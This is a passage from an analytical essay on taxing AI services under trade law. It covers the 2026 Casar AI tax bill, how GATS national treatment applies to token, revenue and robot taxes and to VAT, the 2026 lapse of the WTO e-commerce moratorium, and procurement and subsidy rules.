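Representative Greg Casar and two colleagues introduced the U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) on 6 August. It would tax AI companies and spend the money on jobs. According to PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary of the bill, a company would make two calculations each year and pay the larger amount:

- 2% of the fair market value of the tokens it processed
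- 3% of what it received for AI services, plus certain transactions with related companies

These rates apply while unemployment is at or below 5%, and they rise with unemployment. The bill uses a measure called U-4, which adds people who have given up looking for work to the usual count.

A company with tokens worth $100 million and AI revenue of $100 million would owe $3 million based on its revenue, because the token calculation gives only $2 million. The token calculation gives a higher tax only when the tokens are worth more than 1.5 times the revenue, for example because the company gives much of its AI away. Casar explained the double test in a New York Times interview that TaxProf Blog reposted. If the tax relied on tokens alone, companies could redefine a token to reduce what they owed.

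Open-weight models need a separate rule because their developers might not sell tokens. Under the bill described in Representative Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), a company that deploys such a model pays the tax if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. Suppose an airline downloads a model, replaces its support staff and processes two trillion tokens a year. At a market price of 50 cents per million, the tokens would be worth $1 million, and the airline would owe $20,000 at the starting rate.

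It is less clear how large a company would have to be to pay the tax. Representative Casar describes a tax on "big AI companies" and PRIA refers to large foundation models, meaning general-purpose models that other products build on, but neither summary gives a threshold in dollars or computing power. A separate bill by Senator Bernie Sanders would apply to companies whose gross receipts from AI exceed $200 million, according to Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity*.

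The two summaries of Casar's bill also include no special rule for foreign sellers. They describe the taxpayers as companies that develop, modify or sell access to the models. On that description, a company in Toronto that sold AI to Americans would owe the same tax as one in California.

A foreign government would then have a weak national-treatment claim, because foreign and American AI would pay the same rate. Comparing AI with human work would not help the claim much either. American companies probably supply most of the AI that Americans use, so the tax would fall heavily on domestic suppliers. An identical law in country A, which imports most of its AI, would be much easier to challenge.

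If foreign sellers did not have to pay, American companies would have a grievance, but other governments could not complain, since the GATS protects foreign suppliers only against worse treatment. Critics quoted in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) argue that a tax on providers subsidizes foreign inference (the running of a trained model). According to the paper, that depends on the tax base. In its simulation of AI use in Britain, moving the servers abroad did not reduce revenue from a levy on the AI value recognised in Britain. Only a tax tied to where the servers are would lose revenue that way.

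The rule for open-weight models could still favour some suppliers. A company that sells access to a closed model pays the tax on all its sales, while a company that runs a downloaded model pays only if it is cutting workforce costs. If foreign suppliers mostly sold closed models and domestic ones mostly built on open weights, the foreign suppliers' governments could argue that the bill discriminates in practice.

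### How a revenue threshold can single out foreign firms

Governments often exempt small companies from new taxes, which saves paperwork and sounds fair, but the threshold can determine which countries' companies pay. Suppose seven companies sell AI bookkeeping in country A, and the government taxes only those with worldwide revenue above $500 million, still at 10%.

| Company's home | Worldwide revenue | Sales in country A | Tax |
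|---|---|---|---|
| Country B | $8 billion | $60 million | $6 million |
| Country B | $2 billion | $20 million | $2 million |
| Country C | $900 million | $10 million | $1 million |
| Country C | $80 million | $5 million | $0 |
| Country A | $600 million | $4 million | $0.4 million |
| Country A | $200 million | $36 million | $0 |
| Country A | $40 million | $15 million | $0 |

Foreign companies make 63% of the sales but pay 96% of the tax, because the tax covers 95% of their sales and 7% of domestic companies' sales. The law has this effect even though it does not mention nationality, exempts one foreign company and taxes one domestic company.

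Suppose country A instead taxed companies whose sales *in country A* exceeded $30 million. Only the largest company from country B and the second company from country A would pay, and the tax would raise $9.6 million instead of $9.4 million. It would fall on 63% of foreign sales and 65% of domestic ones. The worldwide threshold would be harder to defend because country A could raise about the same revenue without the lopsided effect.

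Cipollini (2025) argues in *The U.S. Paradox in Responding To Digital Services Taxes* that existing taxes on large digital companies use company size as a proxy for foreign ownership. Italy's, for example, applies above €750 million of worldwide revenue. The United Kingdom's 2% tax reaches only a handful of companies, nearly all American, according to Georgetown Law's *Digital Services Taxes under International Trade Law*. No panel has ruled on such a revenue threshold. A defending government could say that large and small companies are not "like" suppliers, or that its own companies will pay once they grow. But the banana ruling was based on who benefited from a facially neutral rule when the case arose, and gave no weight to the government's aims.

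A worldwide threshold could make country A's tax discriminatory even if a panel found that AI and human bookkeeping were not like services, because the threshold would separate foreign AI companies from domestic ones.

Deductions can have a similar effect. Suppose country A taxes corporate profits at 25% and lets companies deduct the AI tax. A profitable domestic company that pays $10 in AI tax saves $2.50 in income tax. A foreign company with no income-tax bill in country A saves nothing there. Cipollini treats this as a further source of discrimination, but it is a weaker one because the foreign company pays no income tax to country A and may be able to deduct the AI tax at home.

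### Token taxes, revenue taxes and robot taxes

The GATS has special exceptions for direct taxes, so governments have a reason to describe a new AI tax as one. Article XXVIII(o) defines direct taxes as taxes on total income, on total capital, or on "elements of income or of ...". The definition expressly covers taxes on the total wages or salaries that enterprises pay, but it does not cover sales taxes.

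A token tax is almost certainly not a direct tax. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, define it as a surcharge on running AI models, applied at the point of sale, and call it a consumption tax. At a rate of 10%, a provider that billed $1 for tokens would owe 10 cents, whether or not it made a profit. The policy tracker entry *AI Tax and Work Protection Act (HB 10044) was introduced* (Digital Policy Alert, 2026) also lists Casar's bill under indirect taxes.

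Irwin and colleagues would charge the tax where customers use the AI, regardless of where the servers are, which would put foreign and domestic providers on the same terms. They would also exempt sales to businesses, so the tax would fall only on final consumption. Their tax would therefore not apply to the AI bookkeeping that country B's company sells to small firms.

A fixed charge per token would be riskier. If country A charged 10 cents per million tokens, the charge would add 20% to the price of a model that costs 50 cents per million, but only 1% to the price of one that costs $10. If foreign providers mostly sold the cheaper models, country B could claim discrimination in fact. Irwin and colleagues propose separate rates for different families of models because models count tokens differently. Those rates could raise the same problem if each family came from a different country.

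A tax on AI revenue is a closer call. A government could argue that revenue is an "element" of income, and that many countries already collect income tax from foreigners as a percentage of gross payments. But those taxes normally replace a tax on profit. A standalone revenue tax ignores costs. A company with $100 in revenue and $95 in costs makes a profit of $5 but would owe $10 under a 10% revenue tax.

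*Taxing Cross-Border Services*, an IMF working paper by Hebous, Crowley and colleagues (2026), notes that governments design digital services taxes to fall outside tax treaties, which mainly limit taxes on income. If a government told its treaty partners that an AI revenue tax designed this way was not a tax on income, it could hardly argue the opposite before a WTO panel.

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists AI companies and business users as the payers of token taxes, and employers as the payers of robot taxes, layoff taxes and surcharges for displaced workers. Bill Gates has called for a tax on tokens and robots because the present system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines" (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). Employers pay payroll tax on a bookkeeper's salary but not on an AI subscription.

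Whether a payroll-style robot tax counts as a direct tax depends on whether the taxed wages are actually paid. Suppose an employer pays 10% payroll tax on a bookkeeper's salary of $50,000, then replaces the bookkeeper with AI. A robot tax might charge the same $5,000 on the salary the employer no longer pays. This is probably not a direct tax, because the definition covers taxes on wages that enterprises pay. If country A instead charged a higher payroll-tax rate to companies that had automated heavily, the tax would be direct because it would apply to wages those companies still pay.

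| Tax | Tax base | Direct tax under the GATS? |
|---|---|---|
| Token tax | Tokens sold or processed | Almost certainly not |
| AI revenue tax | Gross sales | Probably not |
| Robot tax on saved wages | Wages that nobody pays | Probably not |
| Higher payroll tax for automated firms | Wages actually paid | Yes |
| HIRE Act excise | Payments to foreign suppliers | Probably not |
| HIRE Act denial of deductions | Taxable income | Yes |

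A robot tax on employers may be easier to defend on other grounds. If it applied only when a company replaced its own employees, it would favour work done inside the company. An employee is arguably not a service supplier competing with the company in country B, so there would be no domestic service to compare. Country B would argue that the tax still discourages businesses from buying its service, but to prove less favourable treatment it would need to identify a like domestic service that escapes the tax.

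### The exceptions for direct taxes

Article XIV(d) can excuse a breach of national treatment if the difference in treatment is meant to ensure the "equitable or effective" imposition or collection of direct taxes on foreign services or suppliers. Examples in a footnote include rules to prevent tax avoidance and special rules for taxing non-residents on income from local sources.

The exception suits withholding taxes, under which the customer keeps back part of a payment and sends it to the tax office. Country A can audit its own AI companies more easily than those in country B. Suppose a domestic company with sales of $100 and costs of $70 pays 25% of its $30 profit, or $7.50. Country A could withhold 7.5% of payments to foreign AI companies as a rough equivalent. A foreign company with the same sales but costs of $95 would pay $7.50 on a profit of only $5, but country A could argue that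 withholding is the only effective way to collect the tax.

The HIRE Act's denial of deductions is much harder to fit under this exception. The United States could cite a part of the footnote on how a state allocates deductions to safeguard its tax base. But the bill denies the deduction for every outsourcing payment, including payments at market prices to unrelated suppliers in high-tax countries. The exception concerns tax collection, and the bill's stated aim is employment policy. According to Cole, Moreno said it was meant to hit companies that "hire foreign workers instead of Americans".

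Article XIV(e) excuses breaches of most-favoured-nation treatment that result from a tax treaty. If country A normally withheld 10% from foreign AI companies but had agreed by treaty to withhold only 5% from those in country C, country B could not demand the lower rate. The exception does not cover a government that chooses to tax one country's AI less without such a treaty.

Neither exception covers token taxes or other indirect taxes. A government that taxed foreign tokens more heavily than domestic ones would need to rely on one of the general exceptions, none of which mentions raising revenue.

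### When a tax treaty blocks a complaint

A tax treaty between two countries may keep even a strong national-treatment claim from reaching a panel. Under Article XXII:3, a government may not invoke Article XVII against a measure that falls within the scope of such a treaty. This bar does not cover most-favoured-nation claims. *Direct Taxes and the GATS*, an article in the *Journal of World Trade*, finds the wording ambiguous and notes the lack of case law.

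How far the bar extends depends largely on what "scope" means. Tax treaties typically cover taxes on income and capital, which would exclude token taxes. But the OECD's model treaty, which many countries follow, also has a non-discrimination article that applies to taxes of every kind. If that article sets the scope, the bar could cover a token tax or even a sales tax.

The narrower reading is more convincing for a tax like country A's. The bar makes sense as a way to keep tax disputes in the treaty's own forum. But the model treaty's non-discrimination article mostly protects foreign nationals, local branches and foreign-owned local companies, and hardly covers a company that sells from abroad with no local presence. Country B could therefore lose its WTO claim under the broad reading without gaining an equivalent one under the treaty.

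If two governments disagree about whether a tax treaty between them covers a measure, either can take the question to the WTO's services council, which must refer it to binding arbitration. If the treaty already existed when the WTO agreement took effect in 1995, both governments must consent to arbitration. India and the United States signed theirs in 1989, so if India challenged the HIRE Act, the United States could refuse arbitration on whether the treaty covers it. It is unclear whether a panel could then decide that question. Beyer (2016) discusses the treatment of older treaties as one of several unresolved problems with the article.

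The bar works as intended for the denial of deductions, which is part of the income tax and so would almost certainly fall under a tax treaty. The OECD model also requires a state to let businesses deduct payments to residents of the treaty partner on the same conditions as payments to its own residents. A treaty partner would therefore have a good complaint against this part of the bill, but would have to pursue it under the tax treaty rather than at the WTO. The 25% excise would be easier to challenge at the WTO because it is probably outside the treaty's main provisions.

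### Value-added tax on imported services

Value-added tax (VAT) is a broad tax on consumption that businesses collect at each stage of production, with a credit for the VAT they paid their suppliers. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) reports that about 170 countries have a VAT. A country that charges VAT where the customer is, at the same rate on imported and domestic services, avoids the main national-treatment problem.

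The following prices assume a VAT rate of 20% and customers who cannot claim a credit.

| Tax | Domestic AI | AI from country B | Local accountant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | $40 | $40 | $400 |
| VAT on all bookkeeping | $48 | $48 | $480 |
| VAT on domestic sales only | $48 | $40 | $480 |
| Country A's 10% AI tax | $44 | $44 | $400 |

VAT on all bookkeeping leaves relative prices unchanged. Country B would have no claim even if a panel decided that AI and human bookkeeping were "like" services, because the accountant's clients pay the same rate. If imports were exempt from VAT, domestic AI would cost $8 more than foreign AI. Taxing the import therefore removes a disadvantage for domestic suppliers without creating one for foreign suppliers.

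How VAT is collected depends on the customer. If a VAT-registered business in country A buys AI bookkeeping for $40, it can calculate the $8 VAT itself, report it to the tax office and claim it back as a credit. Under this arrangement, called a reverse charge, the seller in country B doesn't have to register. For sales to consumers, who can't claim a credit, the seller registers and charges the tax, or an online platform collects it.

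Hebous and colleagues call this kind of VAT the most coherent and least distortionary of the taxes on cross-border services they examined. They also found that countries imported fewer digital services after adopting digital services taxes, which suggests that customers bore part of the cost. A government could use this finding to help show that a selective tax on foreign suppliers changes the conditions of competition.

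A broad VAT also avoids the need to define AI. Faivre and Cen (2026) warn in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that "AI-ness" is hard to define along a supply chain of developers, cloud companies and businesses that deploy models. Under a broad VAT, an accountant would pay VAT on the whole fee whether they used AI for half the work or none of it.

Exemptions can make an otherwise neutral VAT discriminatory. Some countries exempt small local sellers but require foreign sellers to register from their first sale. A foreign AI company with sales of $40,000 would have to charge VAT, while a local accountant with the same sales would not. The exception in Article XIV(d) could not excuse this difference because VAT is an indirect tax. The European Union exempts medical care by recognised professionals, so medical advice from an AI company could be subject to VAT when a doctor's advice is not. If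 a state with such an exemption had opened its medical sector, the dispute over whether AI and human services are "like" would arise again.

VAT is poorly suited to slowing automation or raising money from business use of AI, because registered businesses get the tax back and the price advantage of AI over human work stays the same. The United States has no national VAT, and introducing one would be politically difficult.

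### Country A's 10% tax

Country A's tax applies to the sale of AI bookkeeping, so it is an indirect tax and the exception for direct taxes does not apply. A tax treaty between the two countries would probably not block the complaint. The law has no revenue threshold that could separate foreign AI companies from domestic ones, so country B's claim depends on comparing AI companies with human bookkeepers.

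A panel would probably accept that comparison, and the outcome would then depend on market shares. The tax would probably breach national treatment if foreign companies dominate AI bookkeeping and local accountants do most of the rest, but it would probably be lawful if domestic companies provide most of the AI filings.

Country A is unlikely to succeed by arguing that the tax is too small to matter, because country B probably does not have to prove lost sales. The argument also weakens the case for the tax. If a $4 price rise would send few clients back to accountants, the tax would do little to save accountants' jobs.

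If country A mainly wants revenue, it could tax all bookkeeping at the same rate, and country B would have no good claim against the tax. Suppose a human filing costs ten times as much as an AI filing, and people prepare 550,000 of the million filings. A tax of about 0.76% on both would raise as much as a 10% tax on AI filings alone. With the tax, an AI filing would cost about $40.30 and a human filing about $403.

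## Customs duties on electronic transmissions

Country A could also charge 10% only on AI bookkeeping from abroad. That would be a customs duty, which a state charges because a product enters the country. An internal tax, such as VAT or country A's 10% tax on all AI bookkeeping, falls on sales within the country wherever the product comes from.

For goods, the difference between a customs duty and an internal tax determines which rule applies. A country may charge customs duties on foreign goods alone, up to its tariff ceiling, but its internal taxes may not burden imports more than like domestic products. In *China–Auto Parts*, a 2008 ruling on imported car parts, the WTO Appellate Body classified the charge by whether importation itself created the obligation to pay, not by the charge's name. The GATS has no special permission for customs duties, so a duty on a foreign service falls under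 the same rules as any other measure affecting trade in services.

In a declaration of 20 May 1998, WTO members agreed to "continue their current practice of not imposing customs duties on electronic transmissions". This promise, known as the e-commerce moratorium, did not restrict internal taxes, so governments could still charge VAT on foreign software or adopt digital services taxes.

The moratorium also had little legal force. Jose (2026) explains in *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy*, a report for the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), that members adopted it outside the treaties that WTO panels enforce. A government therefore could not have brought a case solely because another had broken it. Members also had to renew it about every two years. It lapsed after the failed conferences in Seattle in 1999 and Cancún in 2003, but members later revived it.

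### Signal or content

The declaration did not define "electronic transmissions". Some developing countries, including Indonesia, argued that the term meant only the carrier signal, the "bits and bytes" that travel over the network. That reading would let a state charge duty on a downloaded film but not on the signal that carried it.

Australia, the European Union, Japan and others replied that the moratorium also covered the content, because the content accounts for nearly all of a transmission's value. Some trade scholars thought the moratorium covered only products that companies used to ship in physical form, such as films, books and software, and left services to the GATS. The table applies each reading to AI output from abroad.

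| AI output from abroad | Signal only | Formerly physical products | All content |
|---|---|---|---|
| A film made with AI, sent as a download | Duty allowed | Duty barred | Duty barred |
| Downloaded model weights | Duty allowed | Duty probably barred, as on software | Duty barred |
| AI bookkeeping or legal advice | Duty allowed | Duty allowed | Duty barred |

The 1998 wording favours the broad reading, since the "current practice" at the time was to charge no duty on either signal or content. A promise about signals alone would also have had little value. But governments that had opened few services to supply from abroad had a reason to resist the broad reading. According to Jose, some feared that a broad moratorium would commit them to opening markets in ways they had never written into their schedules.

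### How the moratorium lapsed

Renewing the moratorium became contentious as digital trade grew. In 2022, India, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Sri Lanka threatened to block renewal. Members agreed to extend the moratorium in the last days of that year's conference and set an expiry date for the first time. In 2024 they renewed it again, until the next conference or 31 March 2026, whichever came first.

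That conference took place in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in late March 2026. The United States wanted a permanent moratorium, while Brazil and a group of African, Caribbean and Pacific countries proposed to extend it only until the following conference. Over four days the United States accepted a time limit, and India and South Africa stopped insisting that the moratorium expire. Bloomberg's *WTO Members Debate Five-Year Extension of E-Commerce Tariff Ban* (2026) describes a draft that extended the moratorium to 30 June 2031, but the final American offer ended on 31 December 2030.

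Brazil and Turkey did not accept it. WTO decisions of this kind need consensus, so their objections blocked it, and the moratorium lapsed when the conference ended on 30 March.

USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) says that Brazil and Turkey blocked an agreement among the 164 other members. A Brazilian diplomat told Reuters that "the US wanted the sky", whereas Brazil wanted the customary two years because nobody could predict what e-commerce would look like in four or five. Brazil later offered four years with a review halfway through but did not win support, according to the Reuters report in AAP's *WTO talks end in deadlock after Brazil blocks deal*. DatamarNews' *WTO talks end in deadlock after Brazil blocks deal on e-commerce duties* reports another diplomat as saying that Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, had made delegates "uncomfortable"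 by suggesting there would be consequences if the United States did not get a long extension. The conference chair, Cameroon's trade minister, said that "we ran out of time".

The two accounts agree on most of the facts. Brazil and Turkey blocked the text, but the United States had asked for more than twice the usual extension, and by the end the two sides were only about a year apart. Such a small gap suggests that the moratorium was not the only thing in dispute. In May, Brazil complained that the conference's organisers had drastically altered draft texts on agriculture and WTO reform, according to *WTO* (Kanth, 2026), a report for the Third World Network, which is critical of the American position.

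### From May to December 2026

The WTO's General Council, which acts for the members between conferences, discussed the matter on 6 and 7 May. *MC14 Decisions Postponed to July GC Meeting* (Geneva Watch, 2026) reports that Turkey said it would no longer oppose a temporary extension, but Brazil still opposed one. The American ambassador had said that the American offer would expire when the meeting ended (Barloon, *WTO General Council Meeting*, 2026).

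The United States then turned to a smaller group of members. It and 18 others pledged not to charge one another customs duties on electronic transmissions from 8 May. The group soon grew to 23 and includes Japan, South Korea, Mexico and the United Kingdom. The pledge covers the content of transmissions as well as the signals.

At the July meeting, the European Union called for a return to a moratorium among all members as "the only viable long-term solution" (EEAS, *EU Statement at the General Council, 14-15 July 2026*, 2026). The council's chair planned new consultations after the summer, but the next meeting, on 5 and 6 October, ended without a decision on the moratorium (Law360, *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*).

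USTR's *WTO remarks and mentions*, a list of American statements, shows no further General Council meeting up to 24 November. On 30 November, Director-General Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala told the WTO's trade negotiations committee that substantive talks had not resumed in any area of negotiation. WTO's *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial* (2026) gives 2028 as the year of the next conference. The General Council could revive the moratorium before then, as it did in 2004, but the moratorium remains lapsed as of early December 2026.

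### The Agreement on Electronic Commerce

The Agreement on Electronic Commerce, a treaty negotiated among 92 WTO members, bans customs duties on electronic transmissions. At Yaoundé, 67 of those members, including China, the European Union, Singapore and the United Kingdom but not the United States, announced that they would bring it into force among themselves. Six countries, among them Chile, Kenya and Saudi Arabia, did not endorse the plan, according to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Digital divide splits another WTO ministerial*.

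Article 11 of the agreement bans customs duties on electronic transmissions, including their content, between a person of one party and a person of another. Jose expects the ban to be permanent. If countries A and B both joined, the ban would cover bookkeeping that the company in country B sends to a shop in country A.

The agreement is not yet in force. Its participants are preparing to ratify it and aim for mid-2027, according to Omnitrans' *WTO members are working to bring an E-Commerce agreement into force* (2026). They call the arrangement interim because they want to add the agreement to Annex 4 of the WTO's founding treaty, which holds agreements that bind only the members that accept them. All WTO members must consent to an addition. The participants sought that consent in February and December 2025 but did not get it.

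Their decision to go ahead anyway has led to a dispute over the agreement's status. In July, India asked on what institutional basis the interim arrangements operate. Pakistan did not object to the agreement's content but opposed using WTO staff and having the Director-General act as depositary, the official who receives the ratifications. The United States said the agreement is "not a WTO agreement", as Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) reports.

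The European Union replied that WTO law does not stop members from applying an agreement before it is incorporated, and that this agreement creates no obligations for non-participants. The participants circulated written answers to India on 24 September. In October the United States argued that the Director-General had no authority to act as depositary, and the European Union again disagreed, according to Trade β Blog.

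This dispute matters less for country A than it may seem, because states that ratify a treaty are bound by it whether or not the WTO recognises it. Unless the agreement is added to Annex 4, however, a WTO panel could not rule that a state had breached it.

### Bans in other trade agreements

Many countries had given up digital customs duties before the moratorium lapsed, which is one reason why Stoel, Wessel and colleagues, in *MC14 a failure to reach consensus*, expect the immediate effect to be muted. The bans differ in ways that matter for AI:

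- The CPTPP, the Pacific agreement that includes Japan and Canada, bans duties on transmissions "including content transmitted electronically", which should cover AI bookkeeping. It expressly leaves room for internal taxes that comply with the rest of the agreement.
- The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada covers "digital products", such as software, text or video produced for commercial sale or distribution. An AI-made film fits this definition easily. A set of accounts that an AI system prepares for one client may not.
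- In the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, 15 Asia-Pacific countries, including China and Indonesia, promise to maintain their practice of charging no duties. But each may adjust that practice in light of later WTO ministerial decisions. A lapse that followed from the 2024 decision might count, though a conference that failed to decide anything is a weak basis for a change.
- The African Continental Free Trade Area's digital protocol exempts only digital products that originate in a member state, so customs officers would have to know where a product comes from.

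The United States has also obtained promises in its recent tariff deals, several of which are permanent and cover content. Jose warns that these deals and the 23-member pledge may lack the exceptions found in ordinary trade agreements. India's position is unclear. Public Citizen's *Trump's Goal for the WTO* notes that the White House announced Indian support for the moratorium in a statement in early 2026, but left out that support in a revised version.

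The HIRE Act's 25% excise would work much like a customs duty. A trading partner could therefore argue that charging it on services delivered online breaks the American promise not to impose customs duties on electronic transmissions. The United States would answer that the excise depends on a payment and on who benefits from the service, rather than on importation.

### What the lapse changes for country A

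Suppose country A charges a 10% duty on AI bookkeeping from abroad. A panel could presume that foreign and domestic AI bookkeeping are "like" services. The duty would make only the foreign service more expensive, so it would breach country A's national-treatment promise, with or without a moratorium.

As with other indirect taxes, market access would not help country B, and the exception for direct taxes would not help country A.

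Legal services are different because country A made no promises about them. Suppose it charges a 25% duty on AI legal advice from abroad. The only WTO promise against such a duty was the moratorium, if read broadly. The moratorium's lapse therefore matters most in sectors where states promised little.

| Duty charged by country A | Before the lapse, on the broad reading | After the lapse | If countries A and B also share a treaty ban that covers content |
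|---|---|---|---|
| 10% on bookkeeping from abroad | Breach of national treatment and of the moratorium | Breach of national treatment | Breach of national treatment and of the ban |
| 25% on legal advice from abroad | Breach of the moratorium only, which no panel could enforce | Lawful if it treats all WTO members alike | Breach of the ban |

The condition about treating all WTO members alike would limit a state's freedom to exempt only those in the 23-member pledge. Suppose country A joined the pledge and then charged the 25% duty only on legal advice from countries outside it. Advice from country C, which is in the pledge, would enter free while like advice from country B was subject to the duty, which would breach most-favoured-nation treatment. The GATS lets states favour partners in trade agreements that open a substantial range of service sectors, but a pledge about duties alone would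 be very unlikely to qualify. A state that exempts the pledge's members would therefore have to exempt the rest of the WTO too, or rely on a broader trade agreement with those members.

If a panel classified some AI output, such as a model on a drive, as a good, country A could lawfully impose a duty on it within country A's tariff ceiling.

### Collecting a duty on an AI service

Even a lawful duty on electronic transmissions would be hard to collect. Customs officers can open a shipping container, but they usually cannot read the messages between a shop in country A and a server in country B because the messages are encrypted. One subscription may produce thousands of messages a month, and counting them would not show which ones contained bookkeeping. The practical solution is to track the payment for the service instead of the transmissions.

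Country A must then value the import. The customs value of goods is normally the price paid, and that method would work for a subscription that covers only bookkeeping. But suppose the company in country B sells its general assistant for $60 a month, and country A charges its 25% duty only on legal advice. If a third of the value lies in legal work, the duty should be $5. Charging it on the whole subscription would bring in $15, of which $10 would fall on bookkeeping and other services. Country A would need the company's usage records to divide the fee, and the company could respond by charging for the bookkeeping and giving the legal advice away. If the whole assistant were free, there would be no price to use as the customs value.

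The origin of a service can also be hard to determine. The company may have its office in country B, rent a model from country C and run it on servers in country D. Country A could often ignore origin if it charged the same duty on imports from every country. But if it has a trade agreement that exempts country C, it needs a rule for deciding which of these places counts as the origin, and the company has a reason to move whatever the rule is based on.

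Country A must also decide when the import takes place and who declares it. If each shop filed its own declaration, it would be filing for $4 of duty a month on bookkeeping. It would be easier to make the foreign company register and pay, as many countries do for VAT. Such a charge may be an internal tax, as some commentators conclude. For services, WTO rules would still cover it, because the GATS covers both taxes and duties, although the same commentators conclude otherwise.

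Indonesia has gone further than any other WTO member toward charging customs duties on electronic transmissions. In 2018 it created tariff heading 99.01 for software and other digital goods that arrive electronically, and set the duty at zero. It considered this consistent with the moratorium, which it read as covering only the signal, not the content. It later required importers to file customs declarations for these products and used the payment to determine the time of import. Because the heading covers digital goods, it would fit a downloaded AI model better than an AI bookkeeping service.

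Indonesia created the paperwork for a digital duty but never raised the rate above zero, so its system doesn't show whether a state can collect one. In a July 2025 framework with the United States, Indonesia agreed to eliminate the tariff lines and suspend the declarations.

### How much revenue is at stake

Estimates of the revenue that governments gave up under the moratorium differ widely. *Growing Trade in Electronic Transmissions* (Banga, 2019), a research paper for UNCTAD, put the potential loss for developing countries at more than $10 billion a year. It estimated online imports of products once shipped physically, such as films, books and software, and applied the tariff ceilings in WTO schedules. Governments often charge much less than those ceilings, so the result is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

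A 2023 OECD paper by Andrenelli and López González found that the average loss was only 0.68% of customs revenue, or 0.1% of all government revenue. The European Centre for International Political Economy, a think tank that favours free trade, argued in 2019 that duties would cost more than they raised. In its model, which covered digital services as well as goods, India would lose 49 times as much in economic output as it gained in duties, and Indonesia 160 times as much. These ratios depend heavily on how far duties raise prices and how other countries respond.

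None of these figures measures trade in AI-delivered services. The potential revenue could become much larger as AI takes over work that people now do locally, but national-treatment commitments would prevent countries from collecting part of it. Developing countries argue that they need duties because their tax systems are weak. This argument is convincing for goods, which customs officers can hold in port until someone pays, but much less so for AI, because a duty on online services would require the same registration of foreign sellers as a VAT.

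Taxing foreign and domestic AI bookkeeping at the same rate could also replace the revenue. In the earlier example of seven companies, foreign firms sold $95 million of AI bookkeeping in country A and domestic firms sold $55 million. If sales stayed the same, a 10% duty on the foreign firms' sales would raise $9.5 million, and so would a tax of about 6.3% on the sales of all seven companies.

Such a tax would not protect domestic AI companies, though, and some governments want duties mainly for that protection. South Africa has argued that young digital firms need time to grow before they face large foreign competitors. Opponents reply that duties raise costs for every business that uses digital services, and that few countries have a market large enough to sustain protected firms. Richer states can instead support their AI companies through subsidies and public purchasing, but many developing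 countries cannot afford to.

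## Favouring domestic AI through purchasing and subsidies

Unlike the tax and the cap, Country A's third measure, the purchasing rule for public bodies, openly favours domestic suppliers. It is still the easiest of the three to defend, because the WTO's services treaty gives governments much more freedom to supply, buy or subsidise services than to tax or restrict them.

A government has the most freedom when it supplies the service itself. Article I:3(b) excludes services that governments supply "in the exercise of governmental authority", meaning neither commercially nor in competition with other suppliers. A tax office could build an AI system to work out everyone's tax bill, and no other government could object under the GATS. But the GATS would probably apply to a government AI bookkeeping service for small businesses, even if it were free, because it would compete with the company in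 country B. No panel has ruled on how much competition it takes to lose the exclusion.

### Government purchasing under the GATS

When government agencies buy services for governmental purposes, Article XIII exempts their purchasing rules from most-favoured-nation treatment, market access and national treatment. Country A could therefore reserve public contracts for its own companies, or share them only with companies from a friendly country C, even in a sector where its schedule reads "none". The article also called for negotiations on procurement by 1997, but members have never agreed on any rules.

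The exemption does not cover services that an agency buys to resell commercially or to use in supplying other services commercially. A ministry's purchase of AI to do its own accounts is clearly exempt. A purchase by a public hospital that treats patients for free probably is too, but one by a state railway that sells tickets at market prices might not be.

To qualify for the exemption, the government must also be buying the thing it discriminates over. *Canada–Renewable Energy*, a 2013 ruling, concerned a similarly worded exemption for goods. Ontario bought electricity at guaranteed prices from wind and solar producers, on condition that they used a minimum share of locally made equipment. The appeals body held that the exemption did not cover this condition, because Ontario was buying electricity, not equipment. By analogy, country A may choose a domestic company to keep a ministry's books,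 but it would have a much weaker case for requiring the companies that build its roads to use domestic AI for their own bookkeeping.

### The Agreement on Government Procurement

Some states have given up much of this freedom by joining the Agreement on Government Procurement (GPA), a WTO treaty that binds only its parties. The European Union, the United States, Japan and Canada are parties, but China and India are not. Each party lists the public bodies and services it opens to the others, and the contract values at which the rules start to apply. For ministries, the usual minimum is 130,000 special drawing rights (the International Monetary Fund's unit of account), or roughly $180,000.

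When a purchase is covered, the buyer must treat services and suppliers from other parties at least as well as domestic ones. It may not treat a locally established company worse because foreigners own it, and it may not demand or reward domestic content. Parties must also let suppliers challenge a purchase before a national court or review body, so a company does not have to persuade its government to bring a case.

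A party's obligations depend largely on what it lists. A party that lists its ministries but not its schools may still reserve school contracts for domestic companies. If it lists accounting but not computer services, a buyer could avoid the rules by arguing that AI bookkeeping is data processing.

The Keep Call Centers in America Act's rule for federal contracts is safe under the GATS but could breach the GPA for any contract that the American lists cover.

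### Subsidies for AI companies

The GPA does not cover grants, loans or tax breaks, and the GATS has no detailed rules on subsidies. Article XV of the GATS commits members to negotiate such rules, but Chen reports only limited progress since 1995. Until members agree on rules, a government harmed by another's subsidy may ask for consultations, and the other government must give the request "sympathetic consideration".

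The United States and China are among the governments that support AI with research money, tax incentives and infrastructure. According to the *Guidelines for the Scheduling of Specific Commitments*, national treatment applies to subsidies in the same way as to other measures. A state that has opened a sector must either list a discriminatory subsidy in its schedule or make it comply with national treatment. Most-favoured-nation treatment also applies to subsidies. Chen's conclusion that a member could heavily subsidise its AI sector and that its trading partners "would have no clear recourse under the GATS" is therefore too broad.

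Soprana likewise counts AI-specific subsidies among the policies that the GATS can cover. APEC's *Subsidies in the GATS* (2006) also lists Article XXIII among the relevant provisions. That article lets a government complain about a measure that breaks no rule but deprives that government of a benefit it could reasonably have expected from a commitment.

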